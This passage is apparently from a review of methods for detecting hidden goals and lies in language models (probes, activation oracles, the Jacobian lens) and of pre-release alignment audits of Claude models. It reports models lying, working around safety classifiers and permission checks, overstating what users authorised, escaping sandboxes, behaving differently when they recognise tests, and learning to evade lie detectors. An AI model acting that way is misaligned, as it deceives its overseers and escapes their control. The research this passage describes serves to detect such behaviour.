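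## Lie probes and verbal descriptions of activations

A model may lie when an auditor asks about its objectives, so researchers have looked for signs of lying in its activations. Some train a small classifier called a probe to score each answer for dishonesty, and others train a language model to describe activations in words. Both methods produce claims that people can check, such as "this answer is a lie" or "the model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'".

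### How a lie probe works

A linear probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).

Here *h* is the model's activation at one layer, *w* is a learned direction, *b* is a learned offset, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In an invented example with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1, the activation (1.5, 0) gives *p* = σ(2) ≈ 0.88, and the activation (0.5, 1) gives *p* = σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 on lies and close to 0 on honest answers. The model doesn't change, and it computes *h* anyway, so running the probe adds very little computation.

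Most of the difficulty in training a lie probe is in collecting examples. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), the standard training data are instruction pairs, in which the same statement follows an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used such pairs in 2025 to train the probe that is now the usual baseline. It averages its score over the tokens of an answer and flags the answer if the average is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary, harmless answers. A probe can separate instruction pairs by detecting the instruction, or the role the model is playing, instead of the lie.

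In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed an alternative called the Did-You-Lie probe. They told models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They then asked which country a famous city is in, using only cities that the model placed correctly under a neutral prompt. Finally, they asked "did you lie in the last message?" and trained the probe on the activation at the model's "yes" or "no".

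### What the label "lie" requires

That last step matters because Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe it is blue, in which case it is lying. But it may also have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex without representing it as false. A probe should give these last two cases a low score, but a benchmark that labelled them as lies would count that as an error.

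Cooney and colleagues checked seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They therefore trained 13 new models, which state a hidden belief in their chain of thought and deny it in their answers. One believes the user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when it translates the user's sentences into French, but when asked about the user's gender, it says it has no information.

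To test whether such beliefs generalized beyond the training examples, they asked new questions in which the user's gender was relevant. Their newest models acted on the planted belief in 78% of cases. By contrast, an earlier model from another group, also trained to believe that the user was female, assumed a male user 23% of the time. Showing that a model believes something it denies is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only test probes on lies that they can expose in some other way.

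Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, partly avoid this problem by distinguishing two kinds of falsehood. A contextual falsehood contradicts something in the transcript, such as the output of a software tool, so anyone can label it and the same example works for every model. Only someone who knows what the model believes can label an introspective falsehood, such as denying a hidden goal. They train a probe on contextual falsehoods and test whether it also detects introspective ones.

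### Probes on unfamiliar lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on models that lied without being told to, for example to cover up insider trading. They reported that it caught at least 96% of the lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues later found a mistake in the released code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the figure fell to 73.2%.

Other kinds of lie have been harder to detect. Kretschmar and colleagues collected 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models in a 2025 benchmark called Liars' Bench. One of its seven datasets uses questions about hazardous knowledge. *The Geometry of Lies* reports that only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies in that dataset. The activations evidently contained a usable signal, but probes trained on the standard pairs didn't find it.

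One explanation is that probes learn something that usually accompanies lying. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested this by telling a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the user expected false statements rather than true ones. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on this test and on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier probes on role-played characters who state falsehoods. It notes that one of these probes, trained on standalone factual statements, can do poorly when the statements appear in a chat.

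Deception may also have no single direction for a linear probe to find. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared the scores of probes aimed at different types of deception in Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. Some scores rose together, some moved in opposite directions and some were unrelated.

Lie detectors can be far worse at catching spontaneous lies than instructed ones. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies in a model with 8 billion parameters and 2% in one with 70 billion. According to the paper, these low rates aren't strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle. In one case, the "deceptive" answer disclosed a security breach in almost the same words as the truthful one.

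### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues compared their probe with the 2025 probe and with a classifier that detects lies from the pattern in a model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated questions asked after its answer. They retrained each detector for every model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers classified as honest, so guessing scores 0.5. AUROC, the same measure as Steerling's AUC, is the chance that a lie scores higher than an honest answer. The table gives medians.

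| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

In the trained liars, the 2025 probe still scored lies above honest answers three quarters of the time, but its flags barely helped to identify lies, which suggests that the threshold no longer suited these models. A language model that read the chain of thought reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours the language model because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in that text.

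Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, got a much more optimistic result with more data and a larger probe. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, and their strongest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. In one test, two models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one is lying. With the reasoning removed, nothing in the text shows which one. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 99.5%, and at a threshold fixed beforehand it caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms.

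They also used the probe to monitor AI agents that had secret instructions to do a harmful side task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". On one benchmark, the probe's AUROC was 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. The difference is small, but the probe takes orders of magnitude less compute to run.

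These results show that probes can score higher than Cooney and colleagues' did. Cooney and colleagues had suggested reading several layers as a possible improvement. But the hidden goals were still planted, the side tasks came from instructions, and Hollinsworth and colleagues describe their training data as largely artificial, with reasoning text in only 5.5% of the examples.

### When lies are rare

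Even an accurate probe can be nearly useless if lies are rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of lies, raises false alarms on 1% of honest answers, and monitors a model that lies once in 10,000 answers. In a million answers, there are 100 lies and 999,900 honest answers:

- real alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999
- share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ 10,094 = 0.94%

Catching every lie would barely help, because false alarms would still outnumber real ones by 100 to 1. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be real.

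The same calculation gives better results for audits. If 10% of models have a hidden objective, as the previous section assumed, and the auditor asks about the right one, the denial test's 94% detection rate and 3% false alarm rate imply that about 78% of alarms would be real. A clean result would lower the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 0.7%. However, the auditor has to think of the right question first, and asking a model with no hidden objective about 100 possible goals would produce about three false alarms.

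In deployment, a developer can use the probe as a first filter and send uncertain cases to a second check that takes more resources. In the example, the second check would cover about 10,000 answers instead of a million. If it kept 90% of the real alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, about 46% of the remaining alarms would be real.

Google DeepMind tested a similar arrangement for its Gemini models, but to detect requests for help with cyberattacks rather than lies. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens. Averaging the scores of all tokens hides a short harmful request in a long text. Taking the highest score finds the request, but it also creates up to a million chances for a false alarm in a harmless text. The probe they selected averages scores over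 windows of ten tokens and then takes the highest average.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless text | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, highest score | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

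The disguised attacks are harmful requests that another model rewrote as stories. When the selected probe passed its least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since put into use probes informed by this work. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe.

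### Training a model against a probe

A developer might also use a lie probe in training, by penalising answers it flags. The model could then become honest, or it could learn to lie in ways the probe misses.

A hypothetical reward scheme shows how both can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point, an undetected lie scores 3 because graders like it, and a detected lie scores −1. If the probe catches a share *s* of lies, lying scores 3 − 4*s* on average, so honesty scores higher when *s* is above one half. But the probe may catch 99% of blatant lies and only 2% of subtle ones. Blatant lies then average −0.96 and subtle ones 2.92, so training removes the blatant lies and rewards the subtle ones. The detector in *Scaling Trends* performed roughly like this, as it was nearly perfect on instructed lies but caught only 2% of spontaneous ones.

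In 2025, Cundy and colleagues used a lie detector in training and found that some models became honest while others learned to evade the detector. Models tended to become honest when the detector caught a large share of lies, when a penalty kept them close to the model they started from, or when they learned from a fixed set of answers. Models that explored by generating their own answers, with a weaker detector and a weaker penalty, tended to learn evasion. This makes sense, since exploration gives a model more chances to find a lie the detector misses.

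Which model's activations the probe reads also matters. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports scores based on the original model's activations. Training doesn't change that model, so the model being trained can lower this score only by writing something different. If the probe instead read the activations of the model being trained, those activations could change while the lie stayed the same. In the example at the start of this section, moving the activation from (1.5, 0) to (0.5, 1) would lower the score from 0.88 to 0.27 without making the answer more truthful.

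### Arguing that a detector will work on future models

In its *Interpretability* research agenda, AISI asks how anyone could argue that a technique developed on current models will work on future ones. One possible argument would start from a "universal lying mechanism" that a model has to use whenever it deceives. AISI lists the existence of such a mechanism as an open question, and the conflicting probe scores in Gemma 2 9B are some evidence against a simple version of it. AISI also asks whether researchers can separate an intention to deceive from related things, such as what the model thinks the user believes.

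A trend across existing models would be another kind of argument. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters and found that all four detected instructed lies better in more capable models. They haven't shown the same for models trained to lie, which are closer to the models an auditor would worry about.

Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that detectors will be one useful tool among many. The strong hope, which they consider far out of reach, is that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a certain goal. Even if the strong hope were realized, the model could still have that goal without being aware of it. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results improve the outlook for both hopes,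 but a safety argument would also need evidence that the error rates hold for lies that researchers did not induce.

Being able to detect a lie also doesn't guarantee being able to prevent it, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), autoencoder features labelled as deception failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying, which may mean that the labels were wrong or that no single feature controls this behaviour.

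### Asking questions about activations

A probe answers one question, which its developer has to choose in advance. LatentQA is a more flexible approach that trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a broad mixture of tasks. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists three components:

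- Conversations in which the oracle answers questions about activations, with answers known from the original text.
- Classification tasks with yes-or-no answers.
- Ordinary web text, where the oracle sees the activations from one passage and predicts the words before or after it.

The last task needs no labels, so researchers can produce as many examples as they want.

In one demonstration, Karvonen and colleagues used a model trained to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word, here "tree", without ever saying it. They gave the oracle activations from a conversation in which the word did not appear and asked about the model's goal and its secret. The oracle identified both. They also found that adding more kinds of training data consistently improved the results, even on tasks unlike those in training.

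The word's absence from the conversation matters because an activation contains a lot of information about the preceding text. An oracle could reconstruct that text and answer from it without detecting anything about the model's reasoning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this text inversion and describes it as a major obstacle to evaluating oracles. For example, if the prompt reveals that a user is a doctor, an oracle could answer "the user is a doctor" just by reconstructing the prompt. A useful test needs a question whose answer can't be worked out from the text.

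### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

Oracles need training questions with known answers, but nobody knows the correct answers to the most interesting questions about a model's reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need known answers. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation *h* into a text *z*. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only *z* and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the activation. Training minimises the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², so a description is good if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it.

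The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, because gradients can't pass through the text it writes. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that led to a smaller reconstruction error.

Starting from plain copies of the model produced nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries that another Claude model had written of the text up to a given token. They measure quality as

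variance explained = 1 − (average reconstruction error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation).

If the error were 0.15 and the distance 0.50, for example, the score would be 0.7. The summaries alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two parts could have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

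The most convincing results are those the researchers confirmed by other means. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it represented the user as possibly a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to search for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

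### How to catch a false description

The descriptions read fluently, but they often contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text never mentioned. False claims about the text remained common throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use several checks:

- Compare the claim with the text. This works only for claims about the text itself.
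- Look for repetition. True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details.
- Delete the claim and reconstruct the activation again. Deleting true claims did more damage on average, but the results were too noisy to judge any single claim.
- Edit the claim and change the model accordingly. The difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and the edited description gives a direction to add to the model.

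In one example of the last check, the model was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, and "habit" with "house", and added the resulting direction to the model's activations at the end of the first line. The model then ended its rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This might only show that adding "mouse" makes the model write "mouse". A second example is harder to explain that way. The prompt asked for an odd number but included a note that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

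Claims about motives are the hardest to verify. In another case, a calculator tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions of its activations mentioned deception, but only at the token where it gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the claim that Claude had worked out 491 in advance, but it couldn't show what Claude intended.

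Evaluation awareness poses the same difficulty, because nobody can observe directly whether the model recognised a test. The researchers used the tool to describe the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript, and counted the model as aware if any description referred to a test. The evidence for this measure is that it changes when it should. Transcripts were flagged more often in tests than in real use, where 2 of 50 coding sessions were flagged, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Anthropic also used the tool in audits before release.

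### The Jacobian lens

Another way to put an activation into words is to ask which words it makes the model more likely to say later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate this directly, with no second model to invent details. Their method, the Jacobian lens, computes

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final ÷ ∂*h*, and lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*)).

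Here *h* is the residual stream at some layer, *h*_final is the residual stream after the last layer at the same token or a later one, and *W* is the unembedding. Each entry of the matrix *J* gives the effect of a small change in one entry of *h* on one entry of *h*_final, averaged over a thousand prompts. Because of the averaging, *J* captures what an activation generally leads the model to say rather than its effect in one text.

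The older logit lens applies *W* to *h* directly, as if later layers left the meaning of each entry unchanged. Suppose a model's activations have just two entries. In the final stream, (1, 0) stands for "web" and (0, 1) for "spider", but the later layers swap the two entries on average. For an earlier activation of (1, 0), the logit lens gives "web", while the Jacobian lens correctly gives "spider".

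Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually up to 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, but in their experiments it has a disproportionate effect on the model's reports and reasoning.

Their main causal test uses questions with an unspoken intermediate step. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, its J-space contains "spider" and it answers 8. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

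In one control, swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which is evidence that the first swap didn't work just because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer 8. In a second control, the researchers located each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside part worked in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part worked in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from influencing the J-space.

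In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space when the model gave no written sign of recognising a test. Removing these words from the J-space sometimes revealed harmful behaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Most of these results come from Anthropic's own models, but *JLence*, an independent reimplementation, runs the method on open models with up to 9 billion parameters.

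### What the J-space leaves out

The lens has one direction for each vocabulary token, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to name, although the researchers have extensions for some of these. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It also fails more often for some concepts. When the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, and number swaps failed especially often.

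More importantly for alignment, much of what a model does bypasses the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could tell when a French sentence interrupted the text. The lens showed "Spanish" in all of these tasks, but the swap affected only some of them. In a related test, the model kept its lines to the right length, but numbers appeared in the lens only when someone asked it to count.

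A person who relied on the lens could therefore make two mistakes. They might see a word such as "trick" and assume it influenced the answer, which only swapping or removing it can show. Or they might see nothing suspicious and conclude that the model had no harmful tendency, when it had learned to act on one automatically. Anthropic says Claude still interacted normally when researchers blocked its J-space, but lost its higher cognitive functions. A model would probably need the J-space to carry out a complicated new scheme, but might not need it for a habit of quietly favouring one side.

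## Alignment audits of frontier models before release

Developers now use several of these methods on their own models before release and publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes how they tested it. Anthropic's cards are the most relevant here because they cover a model's internals as well as its behaviour.

### Behaviour and internals in the system cards

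Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, includes a 49-page alignment assessment, most of which concerns behaviour. In an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 misbehaved slightly more than Claude Opus 5 but less than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic also monitored internal use of the model. In fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions, the model did things such as working around a safety classifier or a broken permission check, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised. In those cases it was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of an independent goal.

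The analysis of internals takes up about four pages in a part on the assessment's reliability, so its main purpose is to check whether the behavioural results can be trusted.

Anthropic had rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low" but raised the rating to "low" with this model. It attributes the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are behavioural evidence.

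Evidence from model internals had more effect on how Anthropic interpreted particular actions. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, sometimes took reckless or destructive steps to reach a user's goal. Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model was aware these actions were transgressive while it took them. This is useful to know because it affects which fixes might work. Clearer instructions could stop an agent that deletes a file without realising it is off limits, but probably not one that knows and deletes it anyway.

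Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it had the best score of any model so far on the automated audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Even so, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the risk at "low" rather than restoring the earlier rating.

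### Suppressing the recognition of a test

The clearest use of internals in these assessments is to check for evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, then weakening that recognition should make it behave worse. A simple version of the experiment works like this:

1. Collect texts that look like tests and similar texts that look like ordinary use. Record the model's activations on both, and subtract the average for ordinary use from the average for tests. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction *v* that should stand for "this is a test".
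2. While the model works through the audit, remove this direction from each activation *h*:

   *h′* = *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*

Auditors can remove the component of a model's activation *h* that lies along a direction *v*. If *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (2, 1), the dot product is 2, and subtracting 2*v* from *h* gives *h′* = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *v*. The auditors run the same scenarios with and without this change and count how often the model misbehaves. They then repeat the run with random directions in place of *v*, because any interference with the activations might make the model behave worse.

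Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 scenarios when intact, in 22 when random directions are removed, and in 35 when the test direction is removed. About 13 of the 15 additional cases then seem to result from removing the test direction in particular, since removing random directions adds 2.

Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes the result in *Claude Opus 4.6*: suppressing the representations led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The suppression had little effect on other evaluations. The scenarios and the weights stayed the same, so the increase must come from the change to the activations, which reading transcripts alone could not have established.

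Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 might be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than in tests. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with a real criminal and the tests would be accurate. According to thezvi, it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to measure the test direction on real attempts at misuse. If it were as active there as in the audit, the second explanation would be much more likely.

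A small increase could also mean that the suppression didn't fully work. Steering made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often, but by some measures it had little effect on the model's unspoken awareness of them. The model may still have recognised many of the tests, and it could behave worse than the experiment showed if it recognised none.

The result also varies between models. In Opus 4.7, released two months later, suppression reportedly increased deceptive behaviour more sharply than in any earlier Claude model. Anthropic called this moderately concerning but still released the model. There was no published threshold for how large an increase would have blocked the release.

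### Fewer escapes, more suspicion

The newest card covers Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one of its main behavioural tests. Anthropic placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine it, and gave it more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by escaping. Anthropic counted how often the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

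Mythos 5 had done so in 39% of scenarios. The table gives the rates for three later models and a measure of their evaluation awareness, taken from their internals during the separate automated audit.

| Model | Scenarios with an escape | Audit transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

The last two models' escape rates differ by only about four scenarios in 1,800, which could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 21% is far too large for that. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected a test, so one worry is that the newer models stay in the sandbox because they recognise they are being tested.

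General awareness of tests probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, since Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness score, yet Mythos 5.1 escaped about six times as often. But the awareness scores come from different scenarios, and Opus 5.5 might be better at recognising this particular sandbox. Rerunning the sandbox test with the test direction suppressed would be a more direct check.

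*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, gives the awareness figures and criticises how Anthropic reports them. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence of awareness is weak, or that awareness is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or higher means the readings connect awareness to a concrete choice. Since only scores of 6 or higher count towards the 43%, the share of transcripts in which the model recognised a test at all may be larger.

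Cheema's main objection is that Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. Recognising a test could make a model more careful, or it could make the model break rules because nothing real seems to be at stake. Safety depends on whether the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test as when it doesn't, which Cheema calls evaluation invariance. A model that recognised every test could still be safe to release if this didn't change its behaviour.

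An estimate from the transcripts alone would be unreliable. Suppose the model shows awareness in 430 of 1,000 transcripts and misbehaves in 4 of those, compared with 16 of the other 570. At the second rate, it would have misbehaved in about 28 of the 1,000 instead of 20. But the scenarios that look most like tests may also have the most obvious wrong answers, so the model might have behaved well in them anyway. Suppression avoids this problem because auditors can compare the model's behavior in the same scenario with and without it.

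### The parts of a safety case

To decide on a release, a developer has to combine such results into a safety case, one argument that the risk is acceptably low. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries, which used it long before AI developers did. A short invented example, for a model that writes code inside a company, shows how an interpretability result could fit in:

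- Claim: the risk that the model deliberately inserts a security hole into the company's code is acceptably low.
- Argument: a model inclined to do this would either do it in realistic simulations or hold back because it recognised them. The evidence makes both unlikely.
- Evidence: the model inserted no security holes in 3,000 simulated tasks, nor in another 3,000 with its test direction suppressed.
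- Assumptions: the simulated tasks resemble the real ones, the researchers would notice a security hole, and suppression works on a model that is hiding its behaviour.

By the 3/*n* rule, the first 3,000 tasks put the rate of sabotage below about 1 in 1,000, but only for a model that doesn't treat tests differently. The second 3,000 are meant to cover a model that does. How much they help depends on the last assumption, which researchers could examine by planting this kind of sabotage in other models. Suppose there was a 2% chance beforehand that the model was hiding such a tendency. If suppression exposes the sabotage in 90% of the planted models, and the same rate applies here, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.2%. If it exposes only 30%, the chance remains about 1.4%, and the same result adds much less to the safety case.

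Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same structure. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, each with a rating. One is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Another is that, if such misalignment existed, catastrophic harm from it would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Because confidence in the safeguards is so low, the argument depends heavily on the absence of such misalignment.

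Anthropic supports that claim with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the models in question, and the alignment assessment. It concludes "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" from each alone, and "very unlikely" from all four combined. This is reasonable if their errors are independent. Four independent pieces of evidence that each halved the odds would together reduce them to a sixteenth. But experience with earlier models also depends partly on tests those models might have recognised, so undetected evaluation awareness could weaken more than one piece of evidence. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

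An audit also assumes that the model can't sabotage it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 made this a separate claim and supported it partly by citing the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. That support weakens as models improve. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

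For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated the August argument instead of writing a new one. According to thezvi's summary in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the model's stronger covert capabilities weakened the claims about unknown misalignment, but Anthropic considered its conclusions well enough supported by other evidence. Thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but worries that if Anthropic judges each model only by what has changed, it may dismiss one small change after another and keep relying on an argument that no longer holds. Developers could guard against this by stating in advance which results would invalidate a safety case, such as a specific rise in misbehaviour under suppression.

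Developers could also prepare a safety case before they train a model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers decisions about development, including training, as well as deployment. Because there are no finished internals to examine at the start of a training run, the case would have to rely on earlier models, the training plan and the security around it, with readings from partly trained versions added as the run continued. Anthropic has made at least one decision at this stage. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company postponed the pre-training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve the protection of its weights and raise its alignment standards first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a precaution and said no incident had caused it.

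### When developers audit their own models

Anthropic has an interest in finding that its models are safe to release, and it chooses which tests to run and what to publish. AI models also do much of the auditing. If the model that judges a transcript was trained in a similar way to the model being audited, it may share that model's flaws and rate its bad behaviour as acceptable. Agreement from a second, similar judge would then be little evidence that the rating is correct.

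The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a report on research priorities in AI safety, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. Its priorities include evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, supported by secure access for independent testers.

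Outside testing already exists, but it may not cover alignment. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before release, using five tasks over ten business days, to study whether the model would speed up AI research. METR states that its summary doesn't attempt to assess the model's alignment, so the testing is no evidence that Opus 5.5 lacks hidden goals. METR received no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

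Despite these objections, internal testing has a practical advantage, since Anthropic can examine the weights, training data and internal use of its models without giving outsiders access to valuable secrets. It has also published results that count against its models, including the change from "very low" to "low" risk and the rise in test awareness. Outsiders have found problems too. One external partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic reported and rated as low in severity. METR also examined the August argument as a whole and, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

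These replies make the published findings more credible, but outsiders still don't know what the cards leave out. An independent team with access to the activations could repeat the suppression experiment with its own scenarios and a judge from another developer. If misbehaviour rose by about the same amount, the rise would be much harder to attribute to Anthropic's choice of scenarios and judge.

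### From the model to its deployment

Even an impartial audit might examine the wrong thing. In Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, the argument starts from

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*),

where *B* is the behaviour of a deployed system, *M* is the model's weights, *S* is the software around the model, such as its prompt, memory and tools, and *C* is the context, including its users and who supervises it. Take two hospitals that use the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to it. The other has the model ask about the patient's allergies and medication before it recommends anything. The weights are identical, but the second system is safer, and tests of the model alone can't distinguish the two.

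Vishwarupe and colleagues support this with two studies. In the first, trained coders examined 11 well-known benchmarks and found that none measured whether an answer helps users check it for themselves. The second study collected 180 transcripts from three frontier models in four software set-ups. A prompt telling the model to help users verify its answers raised one model to the top score on this measure and had no measurable effect on another. Developers therefore can't measure a safeguard's benefit on one model and assume it will be the same for the next.

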